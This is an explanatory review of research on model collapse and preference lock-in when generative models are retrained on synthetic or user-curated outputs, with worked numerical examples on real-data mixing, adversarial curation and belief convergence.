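
Other research suggests that a single human example among a mass of artificial data can prevent collapse. *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), a French news report, attributes this finding to a study in *Physical Review Letters*. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) reports the same finding for exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian.

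In the Gaussian example, adding one real sample per round prevents collapse but doesn't produce a good model. When each round uses 99 samples from the latest model and one new sample from the real distribution, the expected variance settles at about 66% of its original value instead of falling to zero, but the model's mean is typically off by 0.58 of the original standard deviation. The typical error is 0.1 for a Gaussian fitted to 100 real samples. With ten real samples and 90 synthetic ones per round, the expected variance settles at 95%, and the typical error in the mean falls to 0.22.

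In this example, the number of new real samples matters much more than their share. One real sample among a million synthetic ones leads to almost the same long-run result as one among 99, though it takes far more rounds. The real samples also have to be new, because if every round reused the same one, the Gaussian would slowly narrow around that point.

A Gaussian has only two parameters, whereas a language model has billions and has to represent thousands of subjects and languages. One new document about football would not help a model preserve a rare dialect. According to the news report, researchers have not yet tested the idea on large commercial models.

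Even a steady supply of real data may not protect rare content, and ordinary checks can miss the loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on a mixture of new real pictures of clothing and the previous model's output, with random noise added to some of the synthetic pictures. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The noise had made real-looking bags less common and caused the classifier to label pictures of other items as bags.

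A company that only counted how often its model mentioned a minority language or a rare disease could make the same mistake. The number of mentions might stay steady while the details became vague or wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' main contribution is a way to predict such failures with less computation. They measure how a model responds to many training mixtures over a single round, then calculate the probability of failure after several rounds. For nine of the ten types of model they tried on simple two-dimensional data, the predictions were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behaviour kept changing between rounds, the error was about 16 points. The datasets and models were tiny compared with a chatbot's, so the method would need much more testing before a company could rely on it.

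### Models that learn from one another

Most of this research studies one model and its successors, but text on the web comes from many companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents the models as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second learns from the first's output. Both human data sources and models that no longer change are stable points in the network.

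The paper counts a model as collapsed if its error becomes much larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of human data. For a broad range of statistical methods, it proves that collapse depends on which sources each model learns from. A model that learns only from its own output collapses. Other models that learn from it collapse too, even if they also learn from a stable source, because the errors they receive keep growing.

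A model can, however, avoid collapse without direct access to human text. Suppose company A trains on human text, company B trains only on A's output, and company C trains only on B's. C's model will be worse than A's, but its error stays limited because the chain starts with human text. Collapse would occur if B and C trained only on each other's output.

Developers would therefore need to know how much of their own data is human and where the models that wrote the rest got their data. Companies seldom disclose their models' training data in detail. A completely closed loop seems unlikely in practice, because nearly all developers start from human web text. Closed loops are easier to imagine in specialised fields such as medicine, where privacy rules can make real records hard to obtain and developers may share synthetic ones instead.

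Training on the output of several different models may also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that variety across models slows the loss of knowledge. The benefit could be small with today's chatbots, since different companies' models often give similar answers.

### Model-written text on the web

The share of web text written by models is hard to measure because much of their text looks like human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, roughly a thousandth of what people produced. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about 20 years to match the estimated quadrillion tokens of public text. Chatbot use has since grown enormously, but most chatbot answers stay in private conversations.

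The average share of model-written text also matters less than where that text appears. Model-written pages could make up a small part of the web but most of the recent pages on a particular product or holiday destination. Accumulation protects a new subject less because there is no older human text about it.

Wu and colleagues cite evidence that synthetic text has been found in benchmark datasets and the work of paid annotators, as well as on web pages. A company therefore cannot rely on crowdworkers for new human writing unless it can check how they produced the text they sell.

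Companies have several ways to limit the amount of synthetic text in their training data. They can keep collections gathered before chatbots became common, which Schaeffer and colleagues point out the leading companies already have. But old text can't teach a model about later events. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies could share information about which text their models have written. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe proposals to put watermarks, or hidden statistical patterns, in a model's output so that developers can later recognise that output and remove it from training data. This works only for models whose makers add a watermark, and rewriting the text may destroy the watermark.

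A detector that guesses whether a model wrote a page doesn't need the cooperation of the model's developers, but it makes mistakes. If models wrote 30% of the pages in a collection, and a detector removes 90% of those and 5% of the human-written ones, the share written by models falls to about 4%. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, this lowers the floor on the error by a factor of nearly 50, so even an imperfect filter could be very useful.

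The mistakes could still do harm if they mainly affect unusual writing. For example, a filter that mistakes formulaic English by non-native speakers for model output would remove much of what those speakers wrote. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which filtering tended to eliminate the rarest types of content. A company should therefore check which human-written pages its filter removes, as well as how many.

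Filtering training data by subject may also miss traits that pass from one model to another. Xie and Hu describe experiments in which a model that preferred owls generated data unrelated to owls, and another model trained on this data came to prefer owls too. This happened only when both models came from the same base model, so the risk is greater for a company that trains on its own models' output than for one that collects text from many sources.

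### Synthetic data that developers want

Developers also use a lot of synthetic data on purpose. In distillation, they train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", which can make the student much better than it would otherwise be. This is consistent with the research on collapse, because the teacher is more capable than the student and developers usually do this once instead of repeating it for many generations.

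Even one round of distillation can make a model's answers less varied, as it did for the Think version of OLMo 3. Typicality bias could worsen this if it had already narrowed the teacher's answers.

Checking synthetic data reduces the risk of passing on mistakes. If a model solves only about half of a set of maths problems, a program can remove the wrong solutions so that the next model learns from a dataset that is almost entirely correct. The check adds information that the first model didn't have. Barzilai and Shamir cite several papers in which even a little such feedback greatly lowers the risk of collapse. However, the remaining solutions may all use the same method, and most writing has no correct answer for a program to check.

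The best evidence against a general collapse is that leading models have continued to improve through 2026, while OpenAI reports using more and more synthetic data. If synthetic text made models useless after a few generations, as some early coverage suggested, the damage should be visible by now.

But the same models benefited from more computing power and better training methods, which could hide a modest decline. Most benchmarks measure common skills or average performance, so they wouldn't show that a model had become worse at an obscure dialect. A company could check for such declines by setting aside human text on many rare subjects and measuring each new model's loss on every subject separately. It would need to keep this text out of training and add new examples from time to time.

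## When users choose which outputs are trained on

People choose which model outputs to keep or post, so the outputs that return to training aren't a random sample. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only those chosen pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studied training each new model on the outputs that people picked from the last one. It found that repeated selection works much like RLHF, even though nobody trains a reward model.

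### How selection adds up

In each round, the model produces K outputs and a user picks one. The probability of picking output x is e^(r(x)) divided by the sum of e^r over all K outputs, where the reward r represents users' tastes. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next model learns to reproduce the picked outputs.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that

new average of e^r ≥ old average of e^r + ((K − 1) / K) × (variance of e^r) / (highest e^r)

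The average reward therefore keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward. But it can never exceed the highest reward, so the gains shrink towards zero, and the variance shrinks with them. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain. If there are several, they keep their original proportions to one another.

When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the model is the same as one trained by RLHF with optimisation strength β = t. (The paper uses β for the inverse quantity.) Selecting from only a few outputs has a weaker effect, as in best-of-N sampling.

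Suppose a model writes in two styles, A and B, equally often. Users see two outputs at a time and pick A over B 60% of the time. If A's share is p, both outputs are in style A with probability p², and there is one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). A's share in the next round is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2 × p × (1 − p)

The table shows how A's share grows, and what happens if a fifth of each round's training data is real and evenly split between the styles.

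| Round | Only picked outputs | One-fifth real data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 2 | 60% | 57% |
| 3 | 65% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| Long run | 100% | 68% |

Style B eventually disappears even though users would still pick it in 40% of direct comparisons. If users chose from a very large number of outputs instead of two, style A would reach 98% after ten rounds.

With real data, A's share settles at 68% because selection raises it from there to about 72% and the evenly split real data bring it back down. With less real data, the share would drift further. It would settle at 89% if 5% of the data were real, compared with 55% if half were.

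Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if it makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. The threshold is half when users choose between two outputs and three-quarters when they choose from four, as on Midjourney. The example settles with a much smaller share of real data, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

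The real data must also stay independent of users' picks. If a company collects new "human" text from the web each year, and much of it is model output that people chose to post, the supposedly fixed mixture will drift towards style A too. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SynthSentry* that existing remedies for collapse assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text or has labels for it. A company that collects text from the web often meets none of these conditions.

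### Tests on pictures

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each round, an image generator made 50,000 pictures and learned from a selected 2,500 of them. An image classifier stood in for the users. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator produced almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds.

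In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class. This reward didn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier recognised some more easily than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. When two-thirds of the training data were real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

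The second test is closer to what might happen with chatbots. If a model writes more clearly about some subjects or in some dialects than others, users who prefer clear answers could unintentionally remove the others from its outputs. Ferbach and colleagues did not test this with language models or real users.

### Curators who disagree

Differences in users' tastes can help preserve variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied selection by two groups with different preferences. They prove that both groups' favourites survive if users choose from many outputs and the groups' preferences differ enough. The more the preferences differ, the closer each favourite's final share comes to its group's share of the choices.

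They also used CIFAR-10, with each preference favouring one class. The table converts their measure of variety into the number of equally common classes that would give the same value. The quality score measures how much the generated pictures differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| Preferences | Equivalent number of classes | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, split 70 to 30 | 1.0 | 83.2 |
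| Two, split 60 to 40 | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two, split evenly | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Five, split evenly | 5.4 | 35.9 |

More balanced preferences led to more varied and better pictures. But when preferences were split 70 to 30, the generator ended up producing almost only the majority's favourite class.

The two-style example helps explain why. Suppose 70% of users prefer style A, 30% prefer style B, and everyone picks their favourite nine times out of ten. If users choose from very many outputs, A settles at 75%, because the minority can nearly always find something in style B. If they see only two at a time, A wins 66% of the pairs that contain one of each style and eventually takes over. With weaker preferences, A can take over even when users have many outputs to choose from. If everyone picked their favourite only 60% of the time, this would happen whenever more than 60% of users preferred A. Chatbots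 rarely show more than two answers, so disagreement among users may do little to preserve variety.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that with inconsistent raters and no real data, a tiny change in preferences can completely change the long-run result. In the example, A eventually takes over if users pick it 50.5% of the time, and B does if they pick A 49.5% of the time instead. If a fifth of the data is real, A settles at about 51% in the first case and 49% in the second.

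The model owner's choices also affect which outputs survive. *The Alignment Game*, by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), describes a loop in which the owner filters the model's outputs and the public then decides which to share. If the two have some favourites in common, only those survive. If they have none in common, the paper concludes that the owner determines which outputs survive and the public can only choose among them. It also proves that when their preferences differ, no such process can simultaneously preserve both sides' favourites, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from every starting point.

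But the owner's advantage depends on how the two filters combine. If every output has to pass both, and each filter chooses from many outputs, an output's probability is multiplied by an exponential of the owner's reward and an exponential of the public's. The order of the filters therefore makes no difference, and the outputs with the highest combined reward would dominate.

Companies' models can also affect one another. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analysed two models that train on each other's outputs. For a single model, more selection by its users always brings it closer to their preferences. With two models, they show that more selection can have a weaker effect or even move the model away from those preferences, because a change in one model alters the other's training data, and the other's outputs then affect the first.

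### Curators in bad faith

The effects of dishonest selection can also build up over rounds of training. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's service. If the covariance between e^r for honest users and e^r for the attackers is positive, the model still improves by honest users' standards, but if it is negative, the attackers' picks can make the model worse.

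In the two-style example, suppose attackers always pick B when they see one output of each style. If honest users pick A 60% of the time, B takes over once attackers make up more than a sixth of users, because A's share of all picks then falls below half. If honest users pick A 90% of the time, attackers need to make up more than 44% of users. Attacks are therefore most effective where honest users' preferences are weak.

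Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the ten classes from best to worst. When the users chose honestly, the generator made more and more pictures of the favourite class. The researchers then reversed the preferences in 20% of the comparisons. When they picked those comparisons at random, the generator still made a reasonable number of pictures from the favourite classes. When an algorithm picked the most damaging ones, the generator mainly made pictures of the least popular classes, and the pictures didn't look noticeably worse.

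Adding real data brought the mix of classes closer to the original but did not restore users' preferences. This fits the two-style example, since real data limit how far any selection, honest or not, can move a model.

### Preferences that follow the model

All of these results treat people's tastes as fixed, but people may come to like what they see often. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences move slightly towards the model's average output after every round. Without real data, an output with a large enough lead in both the model and users' preferences wins permanently, which they call "winner lock-in".

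In their main experiment, simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, and the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. How fast preferences changed made little difference to the final result. Ferbach and colleagues' generator had also collapsed to aeroplanes when preferences were fixed, so these experiments don't show that lock-in requires changing preferences.

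When 90% of the data was real, the classes stayed close to balanced in both cases. Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data always leads to a single stable result, but at the selection strength they used, the proof applies only if fewer than one training example in ten billion is synthetic. They acknowledge that this limit is conservative, and the experiments are better evidence that real data helps in practice.

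A developer can also protect particular content by choosing which real data to train on. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to make up at least 8% of the output. All four fell short when half the training data was a balanced set of real pictures. When the real pictures were weighted towards the protected classes, all four reached the target with only a third of the data real. The total cost was slightly higher, because the researchers had assumed that pictures of those classes were expensive to collect.

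### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to beliefs in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, then learn again from people who have become more confident in those beliefs. Eventually a population may settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

In their mathematical model, n people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, with some random error, and consult an AI that learns from their opinions. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence. But it already includes their earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence again. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's opinion and λ₂ the weight people give the AI's opinion, where 1 means as much as their own. Lock-in occurs when

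n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Every time an opinion passes from people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by n × λ₁ × λ₂, where n is the number of people. If this factor is above 1, old evidence gains weight exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the group becomes more and more certain of an answer based mostly on its earliest measurements. With 100 people, the factor is above 1 whenever λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1.

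The group almost certainly ends up with a wrong answer, but the error could be small. If 100 people start with independent, unbiased measurements, their average will probably be close to the truth, though they will be far too confident in their answer. The threshold for lock-in also depends on how the AI combines opinions. If the AI took a simple average, each person would have a weight of 1/n, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

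They also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy started with an opinion from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, on subjects such as population decline. Another copy read all the opinions and acted as an expert adviser, which the others consulted before updating their opinions. On all four subjects, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. For example, the copies were divided at the start on whether people would remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals, but after 200 rounds almost all of them were on the same side.

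This simulation is weak evidence about people. The researchers told the copies how much to trust the adviser and gave them no new facts about the world. Every participant was the same model, so its own leanings may have influenced where the opinions ended up. The adviser also read the opinions in its prompt, and nobody retrained a model during the simulation.

### What the chat logs show

Qiu and colleagues analysed about a year of real users' conversations from WildChat. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5, so the logs don't show a general decline.

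The researchers mainly tested whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. Other influences usually change gradually, so a sudden downward bend at that point could be an effect of the update. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three updates with enough data. For one of the three, most of the other measures showed no clear effect.

They also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for each user's identity, language and other differences. Variety appeared to fall after updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. This makes it less likely that the bends came entirely from different people joining the site.

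The updates could have caused the decline without a feedback loop. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people use it for a narrower range of things. It may also give more uniform answers, which users then echo in their next messages. Either could happen even if the company had never trained on users' opinions. The bends are therefore evidence that models influence what people write, but not that the models were repeating what they had learned from users.

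Variety of concepts is also an imperfect measure of belief. People could discuss fewer political subjects without changing their minds about any of them, or converge on one opinion while discussing as many subjects as before. With only three updates, an unrelated event near one of them could affect the result. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

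A company could test the hypothesis by training two versions of a model, one with recent user feedback and one without, and randomly assigning users to one of them for several months. If the loop exists, beliefs should converge more among users of the version trained on recent feedback. Surveys outside the chatbot would measure convergence better than chat messages would. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run similar trials with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers.

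Research on recommendation systems has had similar difficulties. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that in simulations of repeated recommendation and retraining, the variety of what each person consumed fell over time with every system and dataset tested. But Qiu and colleagues note that reviews of real-world research have not firmly established whether recommendations create echo chambers.

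### When selection improves a model

Other researchers think selection makes synthetic data worth using. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) notes that developers already use selection in programming and mathematics. One early method, STaR, trains a model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning reaches the right answer.

This is compatible with Ferbach and colleagues' theory. A perfect checker gives every correct answer the same top reward, so correct answers keep their proportions relative to one another. If a model uses three correct methods 30%, 20% and 10% of the time and is wrong otherwise, perfect selection would change the shares to 50%, 33% and 17%. Users' choices are more likely to reduce variety because users also prefer some acceptable answers to others.

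In practice, training can go wrong even when every example is a success. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to delete unneeded files without removing protected ones or breaking the system. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on recent successful attempts and 500 fixed examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, the success rate was only 3% by the sixth round, and training soon stopped because the model produced too few successes to learn from.

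The best method gave less weight to words to which the model assigned low probability and penalised the model for moving away from the original. Its success rate was 62% in the sixth round and 92% in the tenth. With only the first of these changes, the sixth-round rate was 22%, but retraining on the data from those runs with the best method raised it to 67%. The weak model had therefore collected useful examples, which a developer who judged the data by that model's performance would have discarded. The study covers one narrow task, with three runs for each method.

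Selection can also do harm if the checker compares synthetic examples with a small, biased sample of real ones. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that such a checker will reject unusual but valid examples, which speeds up the loss of variety. They give the example of hospitals that can't pool their records. A hospital that has never treated a rare disease might discard accurate synthetic cases of it because they look unlike its own patients' records. Checking against shared reference data reduced the problem in their experiments.

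For ordinary writing, a company could ask users whether each answer is acceptable instead of which one they like best. If users accepted both styles equally often, neither would become more common. But if they accepted 60% of answers in style A and 40% in style B, the odds of A would rise by half each round, and A would reach 98% after ten rounds. That is faster than when users chose between pairs, so the company would have to check each style's acceptance rate before training on the accepted answers.
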